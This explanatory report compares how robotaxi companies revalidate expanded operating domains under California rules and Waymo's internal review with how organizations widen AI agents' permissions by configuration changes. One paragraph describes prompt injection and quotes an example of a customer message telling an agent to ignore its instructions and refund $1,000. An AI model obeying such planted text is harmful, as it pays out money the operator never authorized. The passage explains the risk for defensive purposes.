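# Widening what autonomous systems may do: revalidation in robotaxis and configuration changes in AI agents

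## What an operating envelope is, and how it gets wider

An operating envelope is the set of limits on where and when an autonomous system may work, what it may do, and how independently it may act. A robotaxi (a self-driving taxi) might be allowed to carry passengers across most of a city but not on snow-covered roads. An AI agent (a language model connected to tools that let it act) might be allowed to look up a customer's order but not cancel it. Operators of both usually start with a narrow envelope and widen it later. Each time they widen it, they are judging that the system will behave acceptably in conditions where it has not yet worked.

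Robotaxi companies typically reach that judgement through revalidation, which means gathering new evidence that the system is acceptably safe after it or its envelope has changed. Organizations that use agents are more likely to make a configuration change, which alters the agent's settings, permissions, tools, data access or instructions but not the model itself.

### The robotaxi's envelope

Engineers use an operational design domain, or ODD, to describe where a driving system may work. The usual definition comes from SAE J3016, the engineering standard that also sets out the levels of driving automation. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) gives it as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system is specifically designed to function. These can include weather, geography, time of day and whether particular road features are present.

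Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), which the Alphabet-owned robotaxi company filed with California's utilities regulator in August, shows how short such a description can be. It lists freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at all speed limits and all hours of the day. It includes all rain and fog but rules out driverless operation when snow or ice has built up widely on the road. A map marks the outer edge. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had last approved this domain in November 2025. The version it approved that March had a smaller map but was otherwise the same.

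The approved domain is an upper limit, and the envelope in force at a given time may be smaller because Waymo can restrict some or all of its cars at certain hours, around certain road features or in certain weather. Waymo designs its cars to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually a safe stop, if they meet conditions outside their current limits. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to certify that it has designed its vehicles to be incapable of driving themselves outside the declared domain.

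The SAE levels, not the ODD, define how much a human has to do. At level 3, a person in the driver's seat must be ready to take over, while at level 4 the system handles its own failures within its domain. Level 5 is the only level that also determines the ODD, which is unlimited, as iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles* explains in its summary of the international standard for specifying these domains.

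### The agent's envelope

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use instead of following a fixed script. The agent plans a step, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides an agent into four components: the model, a harness of instructions and guardrails, the tools, and the environment, meaning where the agent runs and which files, websites and systems it can reach. A configuration change can alter any of the last three, so a company that has never trained a model can change most of an agent's envelope.

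Self-driving cars run a similar loop, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts them as agents too. Language-model agents differ because they are general-purpose. A driving system only drives, even outside its ODD, but the same language model can file expenses, write code or answer a medical question, so whoever deploys it has to set the limits on what it may do.

Before tool-using agents were common, Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending ODDs from driving to AI systems in general. Khlaaf argued that a general model has too many possible applications for its risk to be evaluated without a defined envelope. Aviation regulators avoid that problem by certifying a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, rather than vehicles in general. Khlaaf's five categories are application domain,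 users, attack surface, protected characteristics and assets. An agent's envelope also needs a list of permitted actions. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) includes one in its formal definition, along with the domains in which the agent may reason, the safety properties that must hold in every run, and an autonomy level from L0 to L3.

In plainer terms, six dimensions do for an agent roughly what roads, speeds and weather do for a car:

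- the tools it can call
- the data it can read
- the types of task it takes on
- the limits on what it may spend or do
- the people its work affects
- how much it does without asking

Some agents have tight limits on nearly all of these. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) gives the example of an airline support agent that can look up tickets and issue refunds but cannot browse the internet or run arbitrary code. Agents that operate a computer directly are at the other end. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), points out that such an agent can do whatever a person could do with a browser, a mouse and a keyboard. Counting tools is a poor way to measure an envelope, because all of that access would count as a single tool.

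### Reach and independence

The last of the six dimensions differs in kind from the rest. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes an agent's agency, which depends on the tools it can act with, from its autonomy, which is the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency but may run all day unsupervised, while an agent with a dozen powerful tools may stop for instructions before using any of them.

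Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability and the environment it works in. They illustrate this by describing five ways the same agent, with the same tools, could handle a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans everything and calls on the agent for a summary or a search query. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the plan with the agent and can take over any part of it. At level 3 the agent leads and the user is a consultant, who gives feedback but may have no way to take direct control. At level 4 the user is an approver, who gets involved only when the agent is blocked or about to do something consequential. At level 5 the user is an observer, who has activity logs and an emergency off-switch.

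Usage data offers some support. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked before stopping. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, whereas better models alone should have produced jumps. Working time is a rough proxy, though, because users may have been setting longer tasks.

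Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, accept the distinction but argue that the two aren't independent in practice. The more an agent does alone, the fewer chances people have to correct it, so its reach has to shrink to what it can handle reliably without help. They also separate approval from reversibility, since whether a payment needs someone's approval is a matter of autonomy, while whether the money can be recovered depends on the payment itself.

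Feng and colleagues partly concede this in their proposal for "autonomy certificates", documents in which an outside body would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A new tool that can manipulate a database could invalidate the certificate, because it creates new situations in which the agent should ask. A developer can set agency and autonomy separately, but evidence gathered at one combination does not automatically apply to another.

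### A support agent in three steps

A hypothetical online retailer adds an agent to its customer support team. At first the agent reads order records and incoming messages and summarizes them for an employee, who does everything else. Some months later it starts drafting replies, which the employee checks and sends. Then it gets a tool that issues refunds. An employee initially approves each refund, but the retailer later considers letting the agent auto-approve refunds of up to $50, which means paying them without asking anyone first.

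| Step | What the agent gains | A plausible error | Who can catch it | Agency level (Safin and Balta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads orders | Read-only access to orders and messages | A wrong summary | The employee, before answering | 3 of 5: read-only |
| Drafts replies | Permission to write drafts | A promise the retailer does not honor | The employee, before sending | 4 of 5: writes that are cheap to undo |
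| Issues refunds | A refund tool | Money to the wrong person | The employee before payment; under auto-approve, someone reading the accounts afterwards | 5 of 5: writes that are costly to undo |

Moving to auto-approve shifts the employee's role from approver towards observer. It does not appear as a fourth step because it adds no tool and no data. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists cancelling orders and authorizing large refunds among the actions that should trigger human oversight until confidence in the agent's reliability grows. The retailer still has to decide how much confidence it needs before auto-approving a $50 refund, and what evidence that confidence should rest on.

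### Two routes to a wider envelope

Waymo describes its technology as highly transferable, but commits to completing a validation process before driverless operation begins in any new area. For certain changes, California also requires the company to submit test results and an updated safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. For an AI agent, the equivalent step can be a menu choice. In Anthropic's Claude apps, users can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", and they don't need evidence to choose "always allow".

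Those routes are typical, but there are exceptions on both sides. Waymo opened driverless service in Houston, Dallas and San Antonio on February 24, 2026, in zones of 25 to 60 square miles, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback* (2026). Texas did not require commercial operators to hold a state authorization until May 28, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The requirements are still light, as applicants provide basic company information and certify their own vehicles' compliance, The Dallas Express reports. Waymo's stated testing process covers any new area, whoever regulates it, so the lack of a state requirement doesn't mean the company skipped its tests, but the public had to rely on Waymo's own account of the result.

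Some organizations examine an agent's scope before switching it on. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent. Before launch, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, about 60% of tickets, with no engineer involved. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The remaining 10%, which includes security changes and production deployments, is off limits to the agent. These limits work much like an ODD, although the scores are judgements about consequences and do not measure how often the agent gets a password reset wrong.

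### Where the comparison breaks down

The main similarity between cars and agents is that both can work well inside their envelopes and fail just beyond them. An operator can therefore learn little about city streets from a good record on clear highways, and the retailer can learn little about refunds from good summaries. But cars and agents also differ in ways that affect how anyone should check an expansion.

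A robotaxi operator can map a road network and draw a line around it. Adding a district brings in new streets and leaves the old ones largely as they were, but adding a tool to an AI agent can change what its existing tools make possible. When the retailer's agent could only read, a dishonest message from a customer could at worst distort a summary. Once the agent can issue refunds, the same message could lead it to pay out money, even though its permission to read messages hasn't changed. Five tools make ten pairs, and a sixth adds five more, not counting longer sequences. Safin and Balta count a new tool as extra agency only if it expands what the agent can accomplish in the task at hand. Many pairs will be harmless, but someone has to check them to find out which.

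Agents also receive inputs written to mislead them. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides malicious instructions in content that the agent will process, such as an email or a web page. OpenAI's section on guardrails gives a related example, in which a customer message tells the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. Unlike fog on a robotaxi's route, an attacker can study the system's weaknesses and try again. Anthropic trains its models to recognize injections and monitors traffic for them, but does not guarantee protection. It warns that a more open environment gives attackers more ways to reach the agent, and that giving the agent more tools lets a successful attacker do more.

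An agent's mistakes are generally easier to reverse than a robotaxi's, since an employee can delete a bad draft but nobody can undo a crash. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic found that only 0.8% of actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. However, a Claude model classified the actions, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where undoing work is routine. A retailer whose agents send emails and pay refunds all day should expect a higher share.

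A wider limit can also take effect faster for an agent than for a robotaxi. Waymo can adjust its geographic limits dynamically, so a robotaxi's boundary is partly a setting too, but cars still have to drive to the new streets. Quartz (2026) reported that by June 2026 Tesla had extended its unsupervised robotaxi zone to the whole Austin metropolitan area, in stages that each roughly doubled it. The fleet remained small, with a cumulative high of 25 vehicles in late April, which limited how many miles it could drive in the wider zone. Travel and fleet size don't slow an agent in this way. If the retailer raises its auto-approve limit from $50 to $500 at noon, the new limit can apply to every open conversation a few seconds later, and the agent may have paid out hundreds of refunds before anyone reads the first one.

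## Getting permission for a new city or road type

A robotaxi operator in California cannot widen its envelope as quickly as the retailer can raise a refund limit, because it needs permission first. The DMV decides where and in what conditions driverless cars may run, and an operator must apply for an amendment to go beyond its permit. If it charges fares, it may also need approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger carriers.

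The DMV adopted new rules for these permits on April 28, 2026, about a year after it opened a first draft for public comment. The new rules cover more kinds of change than the old rules and require more evidence. Waymo's largest expansion so far was approved under the old rules.

### Seven changes that need approval first

The new rules contain a list of material changes, meaning changes large enough, under a stated rule, to require revalidation or new approval. The list is in section 228.12(b) of California DMV's *Order to Adopt*. A company with a deployment permit needs an approved amendment before it can:

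- operate at a different SAE level of automation
- use a type of road that is not in the permit
- raise the vehicle's maximum speed by more than 15 mph above the permitted one
- operate in a new geographic area
- remove a restricted condition, such as a kind of weather in which the cars may not drive themselves
- add a make or model of vehicle
- change the days or hours of operation

The last two are additions. The earlier version, California Code of Regulations' *Amendment of Application* (2018), had only the first five.

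The DMV also changed the wording on speed. The 2018 text applied to increases of more than 15 mph but gave no starting point, so an operator could have argued that two successive increases of 10 mph each fell below the threshold. Under the new text, the starting point is the speed on the approved permit, so the second increase would need an amendment. A single increase of up to 15 mph still needs no amendment, although a car at 65 mph carries 69% more kinetic energy than the same car at 50. Speed is the only item with such an allowance. Adding any area outside the approved one requires an amendment, however small the area is.

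### What goes into an amendment

The main document is an updated safety case, in which the company explains how its evidence shows that the system is acceptably safe in five areas. Functional safety covers component failures, and "safety of the intended function" covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed. The other three areas are AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. The supporting data can come from road tests or simulation.

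The California DMV receives a description of the safety case, not the whole file. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the full evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous". It also acknowledges that no single safety standard covers automated driving, so each company must state which standards and methods it used. Reviewers can ask for more information and consult outside experts, but otherwise they judge the company's description without seeing the underlying evidence.

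For an ordinary car, the rules also require the company to complete at least 25,000 autonomous test miles on public roads "throughout the intended operational design domain". The minimum is 10,000 miles for low-speed vehicles and 250,000 for heavy trucks, which can drive up to 200,000 of those miles in other states.

A first permit requires more than an amendment. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, and complete 50,000 miles in each phase before it applies to deploy ordinary cars commercially. The 25,000 miles for an amendment can come from either kind of testing, so a company could meet the minimum for a new city with a safety driver in every car. A first application must also include the previous year's collision reports, hard-braking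 events and cases in which a driverless car became immobilized. The amendment section does not require these again, although permit holders already report their collisions, immobilizations and mileage to the department.

For a large operator, 25,000 miles is very little. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) reports more than 450,000 driverless trips a week across four states. Even if each trip were only a mile long, the fleet would cover 25,000 miles in less than ten hours. That distance can expose common problems, such as an unusual junction that the cars handle badly, but it is far too short to measure the rate of serious crashes. The rule also sets no minimum mileage for each city when a company applies to add two at once, although the company has to test "throughout" the domain.

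The company must also certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside the domain, and describe how a car will react if it ends up outside anyway. It must send local authorities a written notice that gives the domain, the public roads on which the cars will operate, the start date, the days and hours of service, and a contact. The rules give local authorities no power to refuse the service.

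### How the DMV decides

The DMV must approve a complete application if the company's testing satisfies it that the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The old standard required the department to be satisfied that the vehicles were "safe to operate on public roads". The new wording allows some risk to remain after all the planned safeguards are in place. It doesn't define how much is reasonable, either by setting a maximum crash rate or by requiring the cars to outperform human drivers, so two reviewers could read the same safety case and reach different answers without either misapplying the rule.

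The DMV has 30 business days to tell the company if its application is incomplete. Once the application is complete, the DMV has another 30 business days to notify the company of any deficiencies. For cars that need no driver, it must also give public notice and wait 30 days before approving the application. An application that remains incomplete or uncorrected expires one year after the company first submitted it. These rules set no deadline for the final decision, and an approved permit has no expiry date.

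### Changes that need no amendment

A new software release is not on the list, so a company can replace the software that drives its cars without applying for an amendment if the streets, hours, speeds and vehicles stay the same. Companies must certify that they will update the driving system as necessary to improve safety, and when the DMV looks into an incident, it can ask which version the car was running. The DMV can also suspend a permit immediately if a company deploys functions that its application did not disclose. That power could apply to a release that gives the cars a new ability, but not to one that makes them worse at something they already do.

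There is a good reason to exempt routine releases, since a fix for a known fault could otherwise wait months for approval while the faulty version stayed on the road. However, the evidence behind a permit can become outdated. A company could gather its 25,000 miles with one version of the software and open the new city with another, because the amendment section does not tie the miles to a version or limit how old they can be. The DMV expects companies to refine their safety cases throughout the life of the system, but a permit holder has to submit an updated description only when it applies for one of the seven listed changes, unless the department asks for information.

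Fleet size isn't on the list either, so a company can go from ten cars to a thousand in an approved area without an amendment. Each car may be no more likely to crash per mile, but if each drives as much as before, the public's total exposure is a hundred times greater. A large fleet can also fail in ways a small one cannot, such as many cars stopping in the same few streets at once.

How much the list controls depends on how broad the original permit is. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0003* (2025) shows that the company's approved domain included freeways by March 2025, so when Waymo opened freeway rides to the public that November, the road type was already on its permit. A company that obtains a broad domain early can decide by its own internal criteria when to start using each part. The DMV can still restrict the permit, and *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety,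 2026) reports that a year after that launch the agency used this power to ban the company's cars from state freeways as an "imminent hazard".

### The second approval

A DMV permit lets a company put its cars on the road. To charge for rides without a safety driver, the company also needs permission from the CPUC, which concentrates on passengers because the DMV is responsible for driving safety. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that the company submits a passenger safety plan. The plan covers matters such as how riders find the right car and reach a person for help, what happens if someone outside the car threatens them, and how the service works for people with disabilities.

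The commission itself decides on a company's first application. After that, the company must submit a revised plan if it wants to change its operations in a way that would "materially affect the approaches" in its existing plan. Staff can approve the revision without a vote, because they are checking whether it fits what the commission has already authorized. Waymo has been through the process four times.

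| What Waymo wanted to serve | DMV approval | Filing with the CPUC | CPUC approval | Days from filing to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and parts of San Mateo County | Before the filing | December 12, 2022 | August 10, 2023 | 241 |
| Parts of the Los Angeles area and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 11, 2024 | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 | 42 |
| San José and more of the Peninsula | March 17, 2025 | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 54 |
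| More of Northern and Southern California, including Sacramento and San Diego, and a new vehicle, the Ojai | November 21, 2025 | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | 198 |

CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0003* (2025) records 23 responses in support of the San José expansion and no protests. But several opponents of the Los Angeles expansion asked the full commission to review the staff's approval, which the commission upheld in June 2024. Waymo did not have to wait for that decision, since an approval stays in effect during such a review, according to CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*.

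The 2026 expansion was the largest. It covers 18 counties, from Sonoma to San Diego (Electrek, *Waymo wins California approval to expand robotaxis across 18 counties*, 2026). Much of Waymo's revised passenger plan dealt with the service inside the car and the app. For example, riders could now sound the horn to find their car, and support staff could send a replacement car if a trip was interrupted.

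San Diego's transit agency objected that stopped robotaxis could block streets or trolley tracks, and pointed to the December 2025 power outage in San Francisco. It also argued that cities should have a say in whether the service comes to them. The agency's taxicab committee added that robotaxis would put drivers out of work. CPUC staff ruled all of this out of scope, saying that the DMV was responsible for safe operation on public roads and that the other complaints belonged in the commission's separate proceeding on general policy.

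The DMV approved the expansion in November, a month before the outage. When the transit agency cited the outage to support its street-blocking objection, only the CPUC's review was still under way, and that review did not cover road safety. CPUC staff did take up part of the problem in May, when they asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions and accepted its answer. The DMV can also request information or restrict a permit at any time, but the amendment procedure has no step for reopening an approval when relevant evidence arrives before service begins.

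Both of Waymo's 2025 approvals came under the old DMV rules, which appear as deleted text in the marked-up version of California DMV's *Order to Adopt*. A company had to summarize its testing in the intended domain, including locations, mileage and methods. It also had to report each collision in autonomous mode that caused an injury, a death or more than $1,000 of damage to one person's property, and explain the cause and any remedy. The old rules set no minimum mileage and did not require a safety case. Waymo may well have had far more evidence than the rules required, but the 18-county approval does not show that the company met the 2026 requirements. Because the permit does not expire, Waymo will have to submit an updated safety case for that territory only if the DMV asks for one or the company seeks another listed change.

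### Cruise in 2023

On August 10, 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) let Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Waymo had been giving the public free driverless rides for nearly a year. The commission gave the same permission that day to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. Until then, Cruise had been able to charge for driverless rides only at night and in part of the city.

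Eight days later, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed. On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, 75 days after the CPUC's approval. The CPUC also suspended the permits it had issued. The DMV found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It said Cruise had not shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman, but Cruise disputed this.

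The suspension does not prove that widening the hours and area caused the crash, because the car's mistake after the impact could have happened in the old service area. But wider service gives a rare fault more chances to appear, and the CPUC's review was poorly suited to finding this one because it focused on passengers and the injured woman was a pedestrian. The dispute over the video also exposed regulators' dependence on companies for most of the evidence, which is a weakness both when they approve an expansion and when they investigate what went wrong.

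### Other jurisdictions

California's approach is demanding by American standards. A 2021 Arizona law lets a company operate driverless cars after it files a plan for dealing with police and a written statement that its vehicles meet certain requirements, such as being able to reach a minimal risk condition. The filing isn't limited to one city, so a company can expand from Phoenix to Tucson without a new state safety review. Texas still relies on companies' own certifications, and state law prevents cities from adding rules for driverless cars.

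Federal regulation deals mainly with the vehicle. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet national safety standards, or obtain an exemption from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The agency collects crash reports and can order recalls, including for faulty driving software. It can therefore recall a software release that a state never reviewed, but only after someone identifies the defect.

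Great Britain gives local authorities more power. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a permit for an automated passenger service specifies the area it covers. If the service resembles a taxi or private hire service, the local licensing authority must consent. San Diego's transit agency, which regulates taxis, wanted a similar power but could not get it from the CPUC. Requiring local consent involves people who know the streets, but it also lets a licensing authority refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as protecting existing taxi drivers.

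The European Union separates approval of a driving system from approval of where it may operate. A manufacturer obtains type approval, a certificate for a vehicle design, for the driving system and its declared domain. Member states then decide where it may operate, and in Germany a regional authority must approve each operating area. The EU also has a rule for software updates, which California's list leaves out. UN Regulation 156, which applies in the EU, requires a manufacturer to assess whether an update affects anything covered by the type approval. If it does, the manufacturer must return to the approval authority before releasing the update, even if the cars will stay on the same streets.

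## The operator's own readiness review

Many changes to a robotaxi service don't need a regulator's approval. The main check on those changes before they take effect is the operator's own readiness review, in which the operator decides whether, where and at what scale to deploy a release.

Waymo has published an unusually detailed account of its review. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), whose nine authors all work for Waymo, sets out the twelve criteria that the company applies to each release and explains who makes the decision. "Absence of unreasonable risk" is the car industry's standard definition of safety, and California adopted similar wording in 2026. Waymo estimates each release's residual risk, the risk left after all planned safeguards, and compares it with targets set in advance.

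### The twelve criteria

| What Waymo examines | Criteria | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards and requirements | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation | Safeguards against each serious hazard or vulnerability, and a passed test for each requirement or an assessment of the risk of failing it |
| Emergencies that others start | Collision avoidance testing | A minimum score against a model of an attentive human driver |
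| Crash rates | Predicted collision risk | Predicted collisions per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
| Blocked traffic | Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slowdowns and strandings against targets |
| Road rules | Rules of the road compliance | Minimum scores on test scenarios, and target rates for the most important rules |
| People outside cars, and motorcyclists | Vulnerable road users interactions | A qualitative judgement that draws on the results of all the criteria |
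| Severe crashes | High severity assessment | Good coverage of foreseeable scenarios that could badly injure someone, and the rate at which new ones turn up |
| Known faults and field monitoring | Conservative severity estimates; risk management; field safety | Decisions on all open bugs and risks, and a working process for catching new problems after launch |

Several of these criteria measure Waymo's work rather than the car's driving. A complete hazard analysis, for example, shows that engineers looked for dangers in every area they had planned to cover, but not how well the car handles the dangers they found, so other criteria test the driving directly.

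### Collision avoidance and blocked traffic

Collision avoidance testing covers emergencies that another road user starts, such as a driver turning across the robotaxi's path. Waymo compares its software's response to each one with the predicted response of a human driver. One of the models it uses, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), represents a sober driver who is looking at the hazard. This is a higher standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone.

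The tests include thousands of simulated scenarios, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020). Waymo took the first scenarios from crash databases and studies of everyday driving. It groups the scenarios and sets a minimum score for each group. A scenario counts in the software's favor if the software avoids a crash that the human model has, or crashes less severely, and counts against it if the reverse happens.

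In a hypothetical group of 100 scenarios in which a pedestrian steps into the road, the software might avoid six crashes that the human model has, but crash in two scenarios where the model does not. Its net score would be plus four, so the group could pass despite those two crashes. The high severity assessment gives reviewers another chance to catch them. It also covers dangers that the robotaxi creates, which collision avoidance testing leaves out.

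*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, 2026) reports that the scenario set converges on a representative set as Waymo adds cases from more than ten years of road testing. But a set can only be representative of a given operational design domain (ODD). If Waymo adds a new type of road, it has to find out which emergencies happen there before a good score is strong evidence that the system can avoid collisions there.

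The criterion for blocked traffic covers the harm a stopped or slow robotaxi can cause. A robotaxi that is unsure what to do can usually avoid a crash by stopping, but Koopman and Widen (2024) point to reports of stopped robotaxis getting in the way of emergency crews in San Francisco. Waymo therefore predicts how often and for how long its cars will stop or slow down improperly. It has targets for stops near fast traffic, delays to other vehicles, cars that staff have to retrieve, and the crashes these problems might cause.

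These targets depend on the planned size of the deployment. If cars block a lane for one minute in every 1,000 miles, a fleet that drives 1,000 miles a day causes one minute of obstruction a day, and a fleet that drives a million miles a day causes almost 17 hours. But the rate doesn't show how the stops are distributed. A thousand one-minute stops across a city are a nuisance, while the same 1,000 minutes from a hundred cars stuck in one neighborhood for ten minutes each could keep an ambulance out. Waymo's published criterion has no separate target for many cars stopping together.

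### What an approval covers

Waymo approves a release for a particular context, which Favarò and colleagues define as the vehicle and operational configuration, the operational design domain (ODD), the locations and the size of the deployment. A change to any of these can change the result of the review. In an example from Webb and colleagues, a car that is ready for residential streets with a 25 mph limit may need a different analysis before it drives on roads with mixed speeds and traffic conditions.

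One regulatory approval can cover several contexts. The DMV's November 2025 approval let Waymo use its new Ojai vehicle in both its old and new territory. That created three new combinations of vehicle and area: the existing vehicles in the new areas, the Ojai in the old areas, and the Ojai in the new areas. A good record for the existing vehicles in San Francisco is only indirect evidence for any of these combinations.

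The internal review covers new software and larger fleets, which California's list of material changes leaves out. Webb and colleagues also require a new decision for a major hardware change, a move from supervised to driverless operation, or a "significant" expansion of the ODD. Waymo applies the same review to "safety-relevant" software updates, according to *Safe to Deploy*, its plain-language summary of the 2025 criteria. Waymo decides what counts as significant or safety-relevant.

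### Four ways to limit an approval

The reviewers can also attach limits to an approval. Favarò and colleagues describe four:

- They can choose which ODD attributes to include, for example by leaving out dense fog until they have more confidence in how the cars handle it.
- They can release the software gradually across the fleet and in each city, with extra monitoring at the start.
- They can cap the total number of miles that the fleet may drive.
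- They can divide those miles unevenly among cities.

The last option is useful because the same ODD can cover different conditions in different places. Two cities might both fall within the approved range of rainfall, but if one has heavier and less predictable storms, Waymo can allow fewer miles there until it knows more.

Unlike excluding fog, which removes a hazard, capping mileage only limits exposure. If a release causes one injury per million miles, a fleet limited to 100,000 miles a week will injure someone about every ten weeks on average, rather than every week at a million. That gives Waymo more time to find a fault before it does much harm. But a pedestrian who steps in front of a car is in just as much danger under either cap, so a low injury total cannot by itself show that the cars drive acceptably.

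### Who makes the decision

Each evaluation method has an owner, a technical expert who recommends targets for it and writes a report on how the release performed. A steering committee of senior leaders from several departments reviews these reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then approves or rejects the release and sets the mileage, the distribution among cities and the rollout plan. In 2020, Webb and colleagues described the board as executives from safety, engineering and product.

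The board also approves the targets before each evaluation begins, which makes it harder for a team to argue after a disappointing result that the target was too strict. Parallel reviews check whether the support staff and incident teams are ready for the change, such as an expansion from city streets to freeways.

The board weighs the twelve results together, with no formula for combining them and no formal priority among the criteria. A release that misses one target could therefore still go ahead, but a single event can also be enough to stop a release, and Favarò and colleagues say this has happened.

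A separate team of certified safety experts writes Waymo's safety case. They did not develop or run the evaluation methods, which makes it easier for them to question the assumptions behind those methods. Another internal reviewer then checks their work for bias.

### Carrying evidence into a new domain

When Waymo enters a new city, people drive its cars there first. Then the software drives with a trained operator in the car who can take over, and driverless service comes last. Waymo doesn't have to repeat all its earlier testing in each city, because it combines local driving with simulation and data from existing services.

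In one kind of simulation, engineers replay recorded drives with the new software in control. They can do this on a huge scale, but the other people in the recording were reacting to the old software. If the new version brakes earlier, the driver behind might have braked earlier too, or might have hit the car. The simulation has to predict that reaction, and Webb and colleagues acknowledge a "fair degree of uncertainty" about human behavior. Engineers can check the simulated car's behavior more directly, for instance by braking hard on a closed course and comparing the result with the simulation.

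Supervised driving in the new city needs less guesswork because the software drives for most of the trip, and engineers only have to simulate what would have happened if the human operator had not taken over. It is hard to scale because each mile takes a real car and a trained person.

The third source is data from earlier deployments, including those with different software versions. Waymo uses this data if the earlier version remains "behaviorally relevant and in scope". Waymo then combines real and simulated collisions and near misses into a predicted crash rate and compares that rate with a human benchmark adjusted for the conditions.

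For this prediction to hold in the new city, the current software must behave as the old version did in the situations that matter, and the old data must include those situations. City miles, for example, are weak evidence about freeway construction zones, where the cars' behavior led to a recall described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The simulator must also be accurate, and the human benchmark must fit the local roads.

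Incidents with school buses in Austin tested whether earlier safety evidence still applied. Waymo's cars repeatedly passed buses that had stopped for children, which is illegal in Texas. The company issued a recall in December 2025, but another car did the same thing on January 12, 2026, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* gives two possible explanations without claiming to know which is true. The behavior may have been new that school year, in which case safe miles on earlier software had failed to predict it, or it may have been older, in which case Waymo had either missed it or left it unfixed.

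Most of the reports came from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras. The same fault could have existed in other cities without producing many reports, so a clean record there would have been weak evidence that the cars handled school buses correctly.

The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours, but the company refused. According to Koopman, Waymo maintained that its cars already did better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman's own rough estimate was that they did perhaps ten times worse. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman argued that the company should have narrowed its ODD, the first of the four limits available to its reviewers.

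### What outsiders can check

Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets. They argue that industry and regulators should first work out which measures to use and then agree on minimum benchmarks. Without published targets, outsiders can learn that Waymo predicts injury rates and compares them with those of human drivers, but not how far below the human rate a prediction must be, or whether a target has loosened from one release to the next.

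Some of Waymo's caution about numbers is reasonable. Favarò and colleagues argue that no one can yet fully quantify the combined risk from so many different sources. They also reject what they call a "false choice" between judging cars by total harm and judging them by their behavior in individual situations. Koopman and Widen, two prominent critics of the industry, largely agree with them on this point. They argue that a company should not rely on a lower overall crash rate if its cars drive negligently or shift risk onto vulnerable people.

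The bigger disagreement is over who should check the decision. Philip Koopman, a former Carnegie Mellon professor who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, describes himself as the primary author of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles (*Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, 2023). In *Independence and Safety*, he imagines a safety assessor whose boss will receive a large bonus if a robotaxi launches on time and will fire the assessor for objecting. Even an honest, competent assessor would have a strong reason to approve the launch. Stock options that depend on the launch could have a similar effect, even without threats.

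UL 4600 sets rules for assessors to limit this pressure. They must disclose conflicts of interest and show that they are technically competent. They cannot have helped develop the system, and their management chain must be sufficiently independent of the design team. For life-critical systems, an outside body must also accredit their independence.

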